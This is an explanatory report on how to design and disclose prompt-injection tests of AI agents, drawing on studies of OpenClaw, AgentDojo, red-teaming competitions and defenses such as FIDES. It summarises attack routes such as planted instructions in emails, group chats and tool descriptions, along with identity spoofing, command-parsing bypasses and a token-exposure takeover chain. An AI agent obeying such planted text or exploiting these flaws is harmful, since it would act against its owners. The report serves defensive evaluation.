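Tests on live websites are hard to repeat later because the sites change and nobody can restore the old versions. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld, a test of agents that operate a computer, so the benchmark understated the agents' performance on the Chrome tasks by 28%. OSWorld measures ability, but website changes could also distort a security test, because an agent that can't reach the page with the attacker's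 text would appear to have resisted the attack.

Live accounts have a similar problem because they accumulate history. Irarrázaval's email assistant had noted in its memory that it was probably facing a security exercise, so a fresh copy would not have been in the same state when it received email number 501. Chen and colleagues avoid both problems with simulated services that testers can reset to a saved state and that respond the same way each time. But a simulation can omit things that matter on the real service.

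Some researchers withhold attacks because criminals could use them. According to Inspect Evals, the stronger AgentDojo attacks developed by the American and British institutes are not public. Those attacks presumably include the one that raised the attack success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11% to 81%. If so, outsiders can repeat only the 11% result.

Researchers can also let others check an analysis by releasing only part of their materials. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a dataset from a public prompt-injection challenge, includes four of the challenge's defenses in full. Outsiders can verify the reported analysis, though they can't rebuild the whole set of defenses exactly.

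### What can testers preserve?

Complete transcripts let others rescore the results without running the model again. Shahriyar and colleagues demonstrated this by scoring 14,336 saved runs of four small open models under several rules for which cases to count. Their test cases included invoices with a hostile note, which are valid attacks, and invoices with a different payee, which change the task itself. Under a rule that accepted any text sufficiently similar to the original, attacks on the Mistral model succeeded in all 64 tasks, compared with 26 when they counted only valid attacks.

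Saved results can also help correct errors in the statistics. Sakib and colleagues tested whether the effect of an attack's entry point varies between models. They report a test statistic of 1036.4 with 12 degrees of freedom in the main text, but 1351.5 with 26 in the appendix. The analysis they describe should have 12. Either value is overwhelming evidence that the effect varies, so the conclusion holds, but checking the statistic requires the outcome of each run.

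Transcripts can't show how the agent would have responded to a different attack. They may also omit events the tester can't see, such as filtering by the model provider.

A container image (a packaged copy of software and everything it needs to run) can preserve the framework, tools and simulated services. It can't include a hosted model, which runs on the model developer's computers. If the agent calls the model by an undated name, the model can still change, and it is the most important part of the system.

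*SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025) treats results from hosted models as measurements tied to a particular time. Open-weight models don't have this limitation because anyone can keep a copy of the weights. According to the paper, testers can replay a local model's runs exactly if they fix the random seed and settings and use the same hardware and software.

Testers can therefore include an open model as a reference alongside the hosted model they care about. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the hosted model's attack success rates in the original and repeated tests, and $o_1$ and $o_2$ the reference model's rates. An estimate of how much the hosted model itself changed is

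$$(h_2-h_1)-(o_2-o_1)$$

Suppose the hosted model's rate fell from 48% to 31% and the reference model's from 40% to 25%. The reference model did not change, so the test must have become easier to resist, by about 15 points. If the new test affects both models equally, a change in the hosted model accounts for only about 2 points of its 17-point drop. That assumption can be badly wrong, as the interactions between models and frameworks showed. A reference model with a rate near 0% or 100% would also be little use, because its rate could hardly move.

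### Does the conclusion hold on a new system?

A conclusion can hold in a later test even if the exact numbers change. Sakib and colleagues also tested whether an attack's entry point still mattered in new scenarios outside AgentDojo. Gemini 3 Flash was again far more vulnerable through tool descriptions (100% of attacks succeeded) than through tool results (0%), and GPT-4.1 was again more vulnerable through tool results. But Llama 3.3 70B, which had been more vulnerable through tool results on AgentDojo, was now more vulnerable through tool descriptions (75%, compared with 25% through results).

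Llama's reversal comes from only four scenarios, so it may be an accident of which ones were chosen. Models still seem to differ in their weakest entry point, but a buyer shouldn't rely on the AgentDojo result to decide which entry point to protect on a Llama agent.

In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier study of models that rank search results, a field close to agent security. Using the same models and attack prompts, they confirmed that larger models were generally more vulnerable. The earlier study gave few technical details about its test of a complete search system, so they had to design their own version. They also found that the original finding did not apply to every kind of language model. Models with an encoder-decoder architecture, which process the input in a separate component before writing, were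 highly resistant.

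## When is a weakness the framework's own, whatever the model?

Some weaknesses in an agent don't depend on its model. If the framework gives an unauthorized user access, the attack succeeds whichever model is running, and a report can omit the model's name without misleading readers. Three kinds of evidence could show that a weakness belongs to the framework: flaws in its code, attacks that succeed against every model tested, and defenses that should hold for any model.

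### Flaws in the framework's code

Researchers filed 470 security advisories (notices of specific flaws) against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classifies them by component and attack technique. The last column of the table is an inference from the paper's descriptions.

| Component | Advisories | Does an attack need a decision by the model? |
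|---|---|---|
| Gateway that connects the other parts | 121 | Usually not, though some attacks start with a tool call |
| Messaging channels | 119 | Usually not |
| Rules on which commands may run | 77 | Usually, because the model has to issue the command |
| Tools | 69 | Usually, except where outsiders can reach a tool directly |
| Sandbox | 39 | Often |
| Skills and plugins | 28 | Sometimes |
| Text that enters the model's context | 11 | Yes |
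| Other | 6 | Varies |

About half of the advisories (240) concern the gateway and the messaging channels, where an outsider can often attack before any model reads the message. Another 185 concern the command rules, the tools and the sandbox, which are mostly used after the model has chosen an action.

Only 11 advisories (2%) concern text entering the model's context, the subject of prompt-injection tests. This doesn't necessarily mean injection is rare, because advisories record defects that a developer can patch, and a model's general tendency to obey planted text isn't such a defect.

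The identity checks are the clearest case of a flaw that doesn't depend on any decision by the model. Messaging services give each account a permanent identifier and a name that its holder can change. Several of OpenClaw's channels accepted either one when they checked a sender against the owner's list of permitted people, so a stranger could get in by taking a permitted person's name. This mistake accounts for 13 of the 35 messaging advisories in an earlier set from February. OpenClaw's own automated tests for Telegram confirmed that a matching username let the sender in, and defined this as the expected behavior.

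A stranger who gets in this way can give the agent orders as a permitted user. A cautious model might still refuse a dangerous order, so the damage can depend on the model even though the break-in doesn't.

Flaws in command parsing are different. OpenClaw lets an owner list commands that can run without approval, and it applied the list by analyzing each command's text. The computer's command interpreter sometimes read the same text differently, so a forbidden command could pass as a permitted one. The check makes this mistake whichever model wrote the command, but a remote attacker usually has to get the model to write it first. Let $q_M$ be the probability that model $M$ issues the command, and $b_F$ the probability that framework $F$ then lets it run:

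$$P(\text{attack succeeds}) = q_M \, b_F$$

Before a patch, $b_F$ is close to 1 and the attack success rate is roughly $q_M$. A patch brings $b_F$ to zero for every model. A researcher can therefore report the flaw, but not a meaningful success rate, without naming a model.

Some attacks need the model only at the start. Suwansathit and colleagues describe three advisories that combine into a takeover of the host computer. In the first step, a tool call by the agent exposes the gateway's access token. The attacker can then connect directly and loosen the rules on commands without persuading the model again. Suwansathit and colleagues worked from code and patches, so they didn't measure how often any model would make that first call.

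### Twenty-two models, all of them broken

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports an earlier Gray Swan competition, held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated deployments, such as a medical clerk with access to other patients' records. About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded. Every model broke its rules at least once in every scenario.

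That result took many attempts, about 1,860 per model in each scenario if participants spread them evenly. In Gray Swan's later competition, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted every attack in 24 of 37 scenarios. But it faced only about 320 attempts in each, and the definition of a successful attack was stricter, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much models improved.

The organizers of the first competition turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark and ran them on 19 models. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios after one attack per scenario, and most came close to 100% after ten. The paper's "near-100% attack success rates" therefore measure how often at least one of several attacks worked in a scenario, using attacks selected because they had worked before.

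Attacks that beat the more robust models also tended to beat the weaker ones, and models from the same developer had similar weaknesses. But even the most reusable attacks worked better on some models than on others. One template, in which the attacker only had to swap in a new harmful request, succeeded in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. In the later competition, Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one participant, that covered 21 of 41 scenarios and 9 of 13 models.

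"All models are vulnerable" can mean two things, which are easy to confuse:

$$\forall M\,\exists a:\ a \text{ beats } M \qquad\qquad \exists a\,\forall M:\ a \text{ beats } M$$

The first means that every model is vulnerable to at least one attack, and both competitions support it for the models they tested. It is compatible with a 17-fold difference in success rates, as in the later competition. The second is a much stronger claim, because it means that a single attack works against every model.

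Even an attack that works on every model doesn't prove that the weakness is in the framework. Developers train their models in similar ways, so the models may share a weakness. Neither competition compared frameworks, so the results can't show whether the weakness is in the framework or the models.

### One channel, five models, 75 successes

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) reports the best candidate for a framework weakness that affects every model. The study ran OpenClaw on a real server with test accounts for email and chat and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. The attacker had five goals, including transferring money and switching off the firewall. Overall, 10.7% to 29.6% of 169 attacks succeeded, depending on the model. But when the attacker posted the request in a group chat that included the agent, the attack succeeded 15 times out of 15 on every model.

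The last column below leaves out the group chats.

| Underlying model | All 169 attacks | 15 group-chat attacks | Other 154 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7% | 100% | 1.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.6% | 100% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.2% | 100% | 20.1% |
| GLM-5 | 27.8% | 100% | 20.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 100% | 22.7% |

Gemini's attack success rate is about three times Claude's overall, but nearly twelve times Claude's when group chats are excluded. Fifteen of the 18 successful attacks on Claude came through group chats, so an owner who keeps the agent out of groups would learn little from Claude's overall rate.

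Zhao and colleagues found a likely cause in OpenClaw's code. The framework passed group messages to the model under the same "user" label as the owner's requests, but labeled the contents of emails and files as tool results. The model therefore had little basis for distinguishing a stranger in the group from its owner. This labeling makes the attack closer to direct injection than to indirect injection.

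The explanation is plausible, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test it by changing the label and repeating the attacks. The 15 attacks on each model consisted of five requests, each posted on three chat services. If the 15 attacks were independent, the true success rate for each model would be at least 82% with 95% confidence. If the service makes no difference, there are only five independent observations, and the lower bound falls to 55%. The tests also used OpenClaw's default setting, which lets anyone in a group address the agent.

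### What would support a claim about every model?

Testing more models helps less than one might expect. Suppose all $n$ models in a test are vulnerable. The earlier formula for zero successes also works for zero exceptions, so the share of similar models that resist could still be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The bound is 45% for five models and 13% for 22. Both bounds hold only if the testers drew the models at random, but real tests often include several models from one developer and can't include models that don't exist yet. The sample should at least contain the most resistant models available, and the report should give each model's rate and the number of attempts allowed.

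Tracing a weakness to its mechanism gives better evidence. If researchers can point to the code that makes the wrong decision and show that no model output affects it, they don't need to test any models. The identity flaws meet this standard. The group-chat weakness only partly meets it, because a model could still refuse to transfer money based on one chat message.

Researchers can also remove the model's decision from the test. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) tests a system that checks each action against the agent's permissions and earlier actions. Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into AgentDojo runs, as if the model had already obeyed the attacker. The system cut the success rate of data theft to zero, from 75% to 100% depending on the environment. Success rates fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for attacks that destroy data and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that manipulate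 it. These rates don't depend on whether a model would obey the attacker, but they cover only the inserted calls, and an attacker who knew the system's rules might choose others.

### Defenses that should hold for any model

Muruaga's system belongs to a family of defenses that assume an attacker may fool the model and limit what can happen next. FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, shows the principle well. It attaches two labels to every piece of data. One records whether the data is trusted ($T$) or untrusted ($U$), and the other records who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the stricter label wins:

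$$T \sqcup U = U, \qquad \text{readers} = R_1 \cap R_2$$

If Ann and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a summary of both.

Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize recent emails and send the summary to a manager, and one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker.

1. FIDES labels the user's request as trusted and the emails as untrusted. It stores the email text in a variable, so the main model sees the variable's name without its contents.

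2. The main model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarize the variable. The second model reads the attacker's instruction but can't send anything. FIDES stores the summary in another untrusted variable.

3. The main model calls the email tool, with the manager as recipient and the second variable as the message. Ordinary code checks the call before it runs. The choice of tool and recipient must come from trusted data, but the message itself may be untrusted.

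The main model can also open a variable and read it. All its later decisions then count as untrusted, and the code refuses any consequential action, such as a payment. A bad decision by the model can therefore make the task fail, but it can't get a forbidden action past the check.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent, 21 on FIDES without its policy checks and none with them. Under AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks succeeded even with the checks, but they dismissed these after inspecting them by hand. Across all the agents they tested, they dismissed such cases when the checks had already blocked the action, when the policy allowed it (as with some Slack messages), or when the attack only changed some text. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, though a user might still object to a Slack message that an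 attacker had chosen.

#### What still depends on the model?

Usefulness does, to a large extent. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o completed.

| Environment | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

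Security lowered task completion by about 34 points on average across the four environments, from 84% to 50%. With OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, because o1 was better at working with variables.

A security guarantee may not be worth the loss in completed tasks if the agent was already hard to attack. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent that plans its actions before it reads outside content. Adding information-flow checks like those in FIDES reduced successful attacks from four out of 949 to zero, but also reduced the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%.

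Attackers can still influence content. A planted instruction could make the second model in FIDES write a false summary, and how often that works depends on the model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) notes a similar limit for agents that fix their plan in advance. An attacker can't add a tool to the plan but can manipulate what the agent passes to the tools in it.

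The guarantee also depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues assume that user messages and tool descriptions are trustworthy. In LivePI, OpenClaw presented strangers' group messages as user messages, and Sakib and colleagues put their attacks in tool descriptions. If FIDES labeled either as trusted, its checks would let the resulting actions through.

Where a policy leaves a gap, the choice of model matters again. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) compares its own system with two setups based on FIDES. In one set of tests, where the prompt encouraged the agent to follow embedded instructions, attacks on the fuller FIDES setup succeeded 5.0% of the time with GPT-5.6 Luna and 25.0% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Kravchenko and colleagues, who were promoting a rival system, supplied the policies, so these rates are weak evidence of how well FIDES could do with better ones.

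APPA allowed no successful attacks in 1,320 runs with three models, but those runs repeat only 44 task designs, so attacks could still work on up to about 7% of similar designs. On simulated company workflows, agents using APPA completed 88% to 90% of tasks, almost as many as agents without it, so strong restrictions don't always reduce task completion much.

### How do vulnerability records handle the model?

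Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalog of software flaws, identifies a flaw mainly by product and version. This works for OpenClaw's identity flaws, since an owner can check the version number and update, but not for a weakness that appears with one model and not another. In LivePI, a malicious instruction in a local file worked in 25 of 50 cases with GLM-5 and in none of 50 with Claude Opus 4.6, on the same version of OpenClaw. A CVE record can describe the configuration an attack needs, so it could name the model, but the record might become wrong if the developer updated the model under the same name.

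The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of flaws from 0 to 10, based on factors such as the access an attacker needs and the damage that follows. Under version 3.1, scorers are supposed to assume that the product is in the vulnerable configuration. Under version 4.0, they can record that an attack depends on particular conditions in the deployment. Neither version has an entry for the underlying model or for how often an attack succeeds. Scorers who treated the local-file weakness as a flaw in OpenClaw could therefore give it the same base score whether an owner runs GLM-5 or Claude. That is reasonable for a measure of how bad an attack could be, but the score doesn't measure how likely the attack is to succeed.

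### Who should fix it?

The framework's developer should fix any weakness that a code change can remove for every model, including faulty identity checks and faulty command parsing. The developer should also fix unsafe defaults, because many owners never change them.

When the framework correctly marks text as untrusted and the model obeys it anyway, the most direct remedy is for the model's developer to train it better. Researchers disagree about how much to rely on training. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every defense relying on the model's own judgment failed against an adaptive attacker, while a fixed filter that searched replies for the secret never failed. It concludes that a model can't be trusted to enforce its own security policy. *SecPO* argues that training can make a model very robust and that sandboxes fail too. OpenClaw's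 39 sandbox advisories support the point about sandboxes, and the tests of FIDES without its checks support the first paper's case for fixed rules. An owner needs both a well-trained model and fixed rules if a successful attack would do serious harm.

Deployers, who install and configure the agent, know what it can reach. Zhao and colleagues blocked all their attacks on OpenClaw running GPT-5.3-Codex by combining a prompt filter with rules on tool calls. They wrote seven of the rules for that installation, for example to protect the wallet. The defense interrupted only 9 of 899 tool calls during ordinary work. They designed the rules around their own attacks and tested them with one model, so other deployers shouldn't expect the same success rate from copying them.

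Fixing the group-chat weakness takes work from more than one party. OpenClaw's developers had already fixed a similar flaw, in which a message from another agent looked like a request from the user. Their fix gives the model a short note identifying the message's source. A similar note could mark group messages from strangers, but the model's developer would still have to train the model to act on it. Until then, a deployer can restrict who may address the agent in a group.

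## What should a minimum disclosure contain?

Several organizations have published advice on reporting AI tests. Most of it concerns models that answer questions, and little covers agents under attack.

### What existing guidance covers

In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a voluntary draft guide to automated benchmarks for language models and agents. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes several of the draft's practices: evaluators should document their settings, consider publishing results for individual test items as well as totals, and qualify their claims. The draft treats the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, while the Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement.

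The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) is a guide from nine countries and the European Union. It does not cover red teaming or tests of agents. For problems specific to agents, such as framework and sandbox design, it refers readers to other documents, including the NIST draft.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), proposes a broader minimum: the purpose of the test, the method, the model or system and its settings, the limits of the results, and any conflict of interest. It also recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a score of 83 on 100 questions has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so another model's score of 87 is poor evidence that it is better. ISED notes that complex systems require much more detail about the setup, but leaves that topic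 to a companion post from Singapore.

Two research papers propose lists that come closer to what an agent disclosure should contain. Evertz and colleagues recommend reporting the model's version identifier, how and when the researchers accessed the model, the prompt format, the quantization level and the sampling settings. Baek and colleagues add the agent's tools and their versions, its permissions, its initial memory, the state of its environment and records of each run. They also ask testers to define success and to report the attacker's knowledge, access and budget. Neither list includes the substitute model on which attackers tuned their attacks, or the share of requests that a fallback model answered, though either can determine the result.

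Other projects offer formats for reports. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a structured summary of an evaluation's key claims and their justifications. EvalEval, which runs a public catalog of evaluation results, asks contributors for the temperature, maximum output length and framework. For agents, it also asks for the evaluation plan and limits. NIST is drafting a proposed standard for documenting models and datasets. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), also from NIST, describes a general method for designing tests, including tests of agents. None of these is a reporting standard for attacks on agents.

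### Seven details for every report

The fields proposed here are based on this guidance and the test results, and are not an existing standard. Even a news item should include the seven fields in this table. The example entries describe an imaginary test.

| Head | Field | Example entry | Reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Name and version | GPT-4.1 | Changing only the model moved OpenClaw's defense rate from 17% to 83% | Evertz and colleagues |
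| Model | Month of the test | April 2026 | Developers update models without renaming them | Evertz and colleagues |
| Framework | Name and version | OpenClaw 2026.3.12 | Changing only the framework can double the odds of a successful attack | EvalEval |
| Configuration | Safeguards and permissions | Default permissions, no added safeguards | Auto mode cut one model's rate from 31.5% to 0.08% | Baek and colleagues |
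| Attack | Route, and whether static or adaptive | Emails written in advance (static) | One filter stopped every static attack, but 28% of adaptive ones succeeded | Baek and colleagues |
| Attack | Attempts allowed | Up to five per case | The same test gave 4.7% for one attempt and 63% for a hundred | Baek and colleagues |
| Counting | Successes, total and definition of success | The agent sent a secret to the attacker in 12 of 120 cases | "Success" can mean anything from a bad reply to a stolen file | Baek and colleagues |

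Every report should also name the tester and disclose any financial interest in the outcome, as ISED recommends. These facts can affect which results a tester publishes, even though they don't change the measured rate.

#### When the operator doesn't disclose the model

Some hosted products don't tell users which model they run. The objection therefore holds for outside testers, who can't report what the operator keeps secret, but not for the operator, who could disclose the model.

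If the vendor doesn't disclose the model, the tester should write "model undisclosed" and record the product, the subscription plan, the visible settings and the exact dates. The result then describes the whole product on those dates and can't support separate claims about the framework or the model. Asking the agent which model it runs on is unreliable, because its answer depends on its prompt and training. More than one model may also be answering, as in the test where Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1.

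A tester can check for silent changes by running the same small set of attacks at the start and end of the test period, but this catches only large changes. With 50 attacks and a success rate near 20%, the rate would have to change by about 16 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

### What papers and system cards should add

ISED suggests that disclosure should be proportionate to a system's potential impact and risk. Papers and system cards also need more detail than news items because people compare, cite and try to repeat their results. Both should add the 14 fields below, which continue the imaginary test.

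| Head | Field | Example entry | Reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact identifier and access route | gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, through the developer's programming interface | Two snapshots of GPT-3.5 Turbo had rates of 4.6% and 16.1% | Evertz and colleagues |
| Model | Precision, host and serving software | Not applicable (for an open model: 4-bit, own server, Ollama) | CodeLlama's rate at 4 bits was 15% or 58%, depending on the packaged version | Evertz and colleagues |
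| Model | Requests that another model answered | None, according to the developer | A fallback model can produce almost the whole measured rate | Anthropic's practice |
| Framework | Exact build, tools and starting memory | Container image in the repository; email and file tools; empty memory | An attack fails if it needs a tool that the agent lacks | Baek and colleagues |
| Configuration | System prompt | OpenClaw's default, full text in the appendix | An agent told to ask before acting can look resistant to injection | Baek and colleagues |
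| Configuration | Sampling and reasoning settings | Temperature 1, no reasoning | Reasoning lowered one model's rate in coding and raised it in browsing | Evertz and colleagues, EvalEval |
| Configuration | Context limit | 100,000 tokens, never reached | The framework may drop the attack, or the warning against it | Evertz and colleagues |
| Configuration | Restrictions and approvals | Commands ran in a sandbox; nobody answered approval requests | An unanswered request can count as a blocked attack | Baek and colleagues, NIST |
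| Attack | Attacker's knowledge and access | Could send email but not see replies | An attacker who sees replies can learn from failure | Baek and colleagues, Yang and colleagues |
| Attack | Origin of the attacks | 30 techniques, tuned on Qwen3-32B for up to ten rounds | Attacks tuned on one model can fail on another | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
| Counting | Judge, and how often it errs | A script checked sent mail; a person reviewed 50 runs and found no errors | At low rates, most reported successes can be false | ISED, Evertz and colleagues |
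| Counting | Result of every run | All 600 results in the repository | Others can recalculate the rate under a different rule | Princeton University |
| Counting | Uncertainty | 10%, 95% interval 6–17% | Small tests can't separate similar systems | ISED |
| Counting | Ordinary tasks completed | 88 of 100 without attacks, 80 of 100 with them | An agent that does nothing resists every attack | Baek and colleagues |

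Some of these sources address a different kind of test. The international network, for example, asks evaluators who refine a test in stages to document what they changed at each stage, why, and how it affected the results. This advice is about prompts and scoring rules, but it applies equally well to developing attacks. To prevent cheating, NIST suggests standard rules about what agents may do in each benchmark, and the same rules would make attack results easier to compare.

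A tester could fill in every field and still tell readers very little by writing "default settings" throughout. ISED warns that overly rigid reporting standards can encourage gaming, and Evertz and colleagues don't intend their guidelines as a fixed checklist. Each entry should be specific enough that it would have to change if the setting changed. For OpenClaw, "default permissions" is adequate only with a version number, because the default sandboxing changed at the end of March 2026.

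#### Trade secrets

Companies may object that a system prompt or a safeguard took effort to develop and that competitors could copy it. This is a reasonable argument for withholding the full text of a prompt, the rules inside a classifier or the details of an unreleased model, but not for leaving out most of the other fields. A company reveals almost nothing by stating that reasoning was on, that the attacker had ten attempts or that a classifier screened the inputs.

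A company can also let others verify a secret prompt later without publishing it now. It combines the prompt $s$ with a long random string $r$ and publishes only a fingerprint of the two:

$$c = H(r \,\|\, s)$$

Here $H$ is a standard hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes if the text does, and $\|$ joins two texts. The company keeps $r$ secret so that nobody can test guesses about the prompt against $c$. An auditor who later receives $r$ and $s$ can recompute $c$ and confirm that $s$ is the prompt the company committed to. If the company reuses $r$, readers can also see whether the prompt changed between two tests.

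The company should describe in words any prompt instructions such as "ask before acting", because readers can't learn them from the fingerprint. The fingerprint also doesn't help an outsider rebuild the test.

#### Help for attackers

Publishing a working attack before the developer has fixed the weakness can put users at risk, which is a strong reason not to publish it yet. ISED recommends different levels of detail for different audiences. Developers may need the full attack to fix the problem, and trusted bodies such as government institutes can receive sensitive material under suitable controls. The public should get enough detail to assess the result without learning the technique. Testers who withhold attacks should say so, and say who can obtain them and whether they will be published after a fix.

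None of the 21 fields requires the attack text. An attacker might use the models' names to find weak targets, but anyone with access to the same models can find their weaknesses by testing them. Owners benefit more from the names, because they need to know which model failed to decide whether to replace it. Secrecy makes more sense for a particular deployment, and a bank has good reason not to announce which model reads its email. But that doesn't justify omitting the model from a laboratory result.

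Hiding a defense gives limited protection anyway, since AutoDojo's adaptive attacks often got past a filter without knowing which defense the agent used.

Published attacks can end up in the training data of later models, which may then resist those attacks without resisting new ones. ISED therefore recommends keeping a large part of a test set private and comparing results on the public and private parts. If a new model resists the public attacks much better than similar private ones, the public result probably overstates its security.

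### The form completed for one study

Shan and colleagues published the six-model comparison on OpenClaw. The table shows the form filled in from their paper, starting with the seven details that every report should include.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | All six named, from Claude Opus 4.6 to DeepSeek V3.2 |
| Month of the test | **Blank** |
| Framework name and version | OpenClaw, "main development branch"; version **blank** |
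| Safeguards and permissions | Tested without and with an approval layer on its "strict" policy |
| Route, and whether static or adaptive | 47 fixed scenarios, one of them indirect |
| Attempts allowed | Up to three conversational turns per scenario |
| Successes, total and definition | For Claude, 39 of 47 blocked without the layer; definition of "blocked" **blank** |
| Exact identifier and access route | **Blank** |
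| Precision, host and serving software | **Blank** |
| Requests that another model answered | **Blank** |
| Exact build, tools and starting memory | Tools to run commands and to read, write and edit files, on macOS; build and memory **blank** |
| System prompt | **Blank** |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | **Blank** |
| Context limit | **Blank** |
| Restrictions and approvals | Outside network requests intercepted, writes to system folders redirected; who answered approval requests **blank** |
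| Attacker's knowledge and access | Remote, local and combined attackers, none able to change OpenClaw's code |
| Origin of the attacks | Typical cases from existing catalogs of attack techniques |
| Judge, and how often it errs | **Blank** |
| Result of every run | Totals and a few individual scenarios; the rest **blank** |
| Uncertainty | **Blank** |
| Ordinary tasks completed | **Blank** |

Six fields are complete, five are partly complete and ten are blank, though the released code may fill some of the gaps. Seven of the blank fields needed only a line or two of text: the month, identifiers, hosts, system prompt, sampling settings, context limit and judge. An eighth, the confidence intervals, can be calculated from the published counts. Only the developers could say for certain whether another model answered some of the requests. The field for ordinary tasks is the only one that would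 have required more test runs.

The missing definition of "blocked" is probably the most serious gap. In two of the 47 scenarios, the user makes a harmless request, such as reading a file, and the test checks whether the agent does anything unnecessary. An agent that refused to read the file would be useless, but it isn't clear whether its refusal would count as a block. The test setup also intercepted requests to outside servers for safety, so an agent could try to send stolen data and fail only because of the setup. The paper doesn't specify whether such a run counted as blocked.

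Shan and colleagues include a statement on how they used AI to prepare the paper, which many publishers now expect. Conferences and journals could make a form describing the tested system just as routine. ISED already expects evaluators to use report templates more and points to one from CAISI.

### A sentence for the headline claim

Readers often see only the headline or the abstract, so the main claim has to carry the essential details itself. The seven fit into one sentence:

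> In [month and year], [attack and attempts allowed] succeeded in [number] of [total] [cases or runs] against [framework and version] running [model and version] with [safeguards and permissions], where success meant [outcome].

For the imaginary test, the claim would be:

> In April 2026, prewritten emails got OpenClaw 2026.3.12 to send a secret to the attacker in 12 of 120 cases, with up to five attempts per case. The agent ran GPT-4.1 with default permissions and no added safeguards.

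"OpenClaw scored 2/100" needs a small change to the template, because the scanner produces a score instead of a single success rate:

> In January 2026, OpenClaw running Gemini 3 Pro scored 2 out of 100 (higher is safer) in an automated ZeroLeaks scan. The scan succeeded in 84% of its attempts to extract OpenClaw's instructions and 91% of its attempts to inject new ones.

A complete version would add OpenClaw's version and permissions, the Gemini snapshot and the counts behind the percentages. When space is very short, "OpenClaw scored 2/100 with Gemini 3 Pro and 39/100 with Opus 4.5" is much better than the original. With only nine more words, it shows that the score depends on the model as well as on OpenClaw.

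#### Results that soon go out of date

New models and framework versions appear so often that a result may describe a discontinued system within months. Old absolute rates are therefore a poor basis for choosing a product. A newer version isn't necessarily safer, since PromptArmor's rate for Kimi rose from one version to the next.

Disclosure is more useful when systems change rapidly. A reader who knows the version and date can see that a result is old, while an undated claim about "OpenClaw" appears to apply indefinitely. Readers can also use the form to check whether a result is out of date, which it is if any entry under model, framework or configuration has changed. The template uses the past tense ("OpenClaw scored") because the present tense would suggest a lasting property rather than the result of a test.

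Some findings remain useful after the reported rates are outdated. The comparison between static and adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini still helps show how to test a filter, though few people would now choose that model for an agent.

### The smallest useful experiment

Good disclosure lets readers see which system a tester attacked, but testing a single combination of model and framework can't show which part was responsible for the result. To separate their effects, a tester needs at least two models, each run on the same two frameworks, with the same attacks and counting rule throughout and several runs of each scenario.

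The four attack success rates allow different conclusions:

- If one framework has a clearly higher rate with both models, it is probably weaker, at least with similar models.
- If one model has a clearly higher rate on both frameworks, the model is probably weaker.
- If only one combination has a high rate, the tester should report a problem with that combination and not blame either part.

To complete such a design for Google ADK, Chen and colleagues needed only two more combinations, GPT-5.2 on Google ADK and Gemini 3 Pro on OpenClaw. A random sample of 300 of the 1,998 indirect attacks would have been enough to measure the rate for each to within about six percentage points.

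#### What to hold constant

Changing the framework usually changes the default prompt and tools too. Yang and colleagues, in their review of multi-agent security, ask researchers to vary one part of a configuration at a time where possible and to report any changes that occur together. A tester comparing two frameworks could run both as shipped to show a buyer which product is safer, or give both the same prompt and tools to show how much the rest of the software matters. Both designs are useful, and the tester should report which one they used.

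The two models should come from different developers, because models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses. Shahriar and colleagues surveyed 274 papers and found GPT models in almost all of them, so a second model from another developer would usually add more than a second GPT model.

Attacks tuned on one of the four combinations would make that combination look weaker than the others. Testers can avoid this by tuning the attacks on a separate system, or by putting the same effort into tuning them on each combination. The attacks also need to be moderately strong, because success rates near 0% or 100% hide differences between combinations.

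#### How many scenarios and how many runs?

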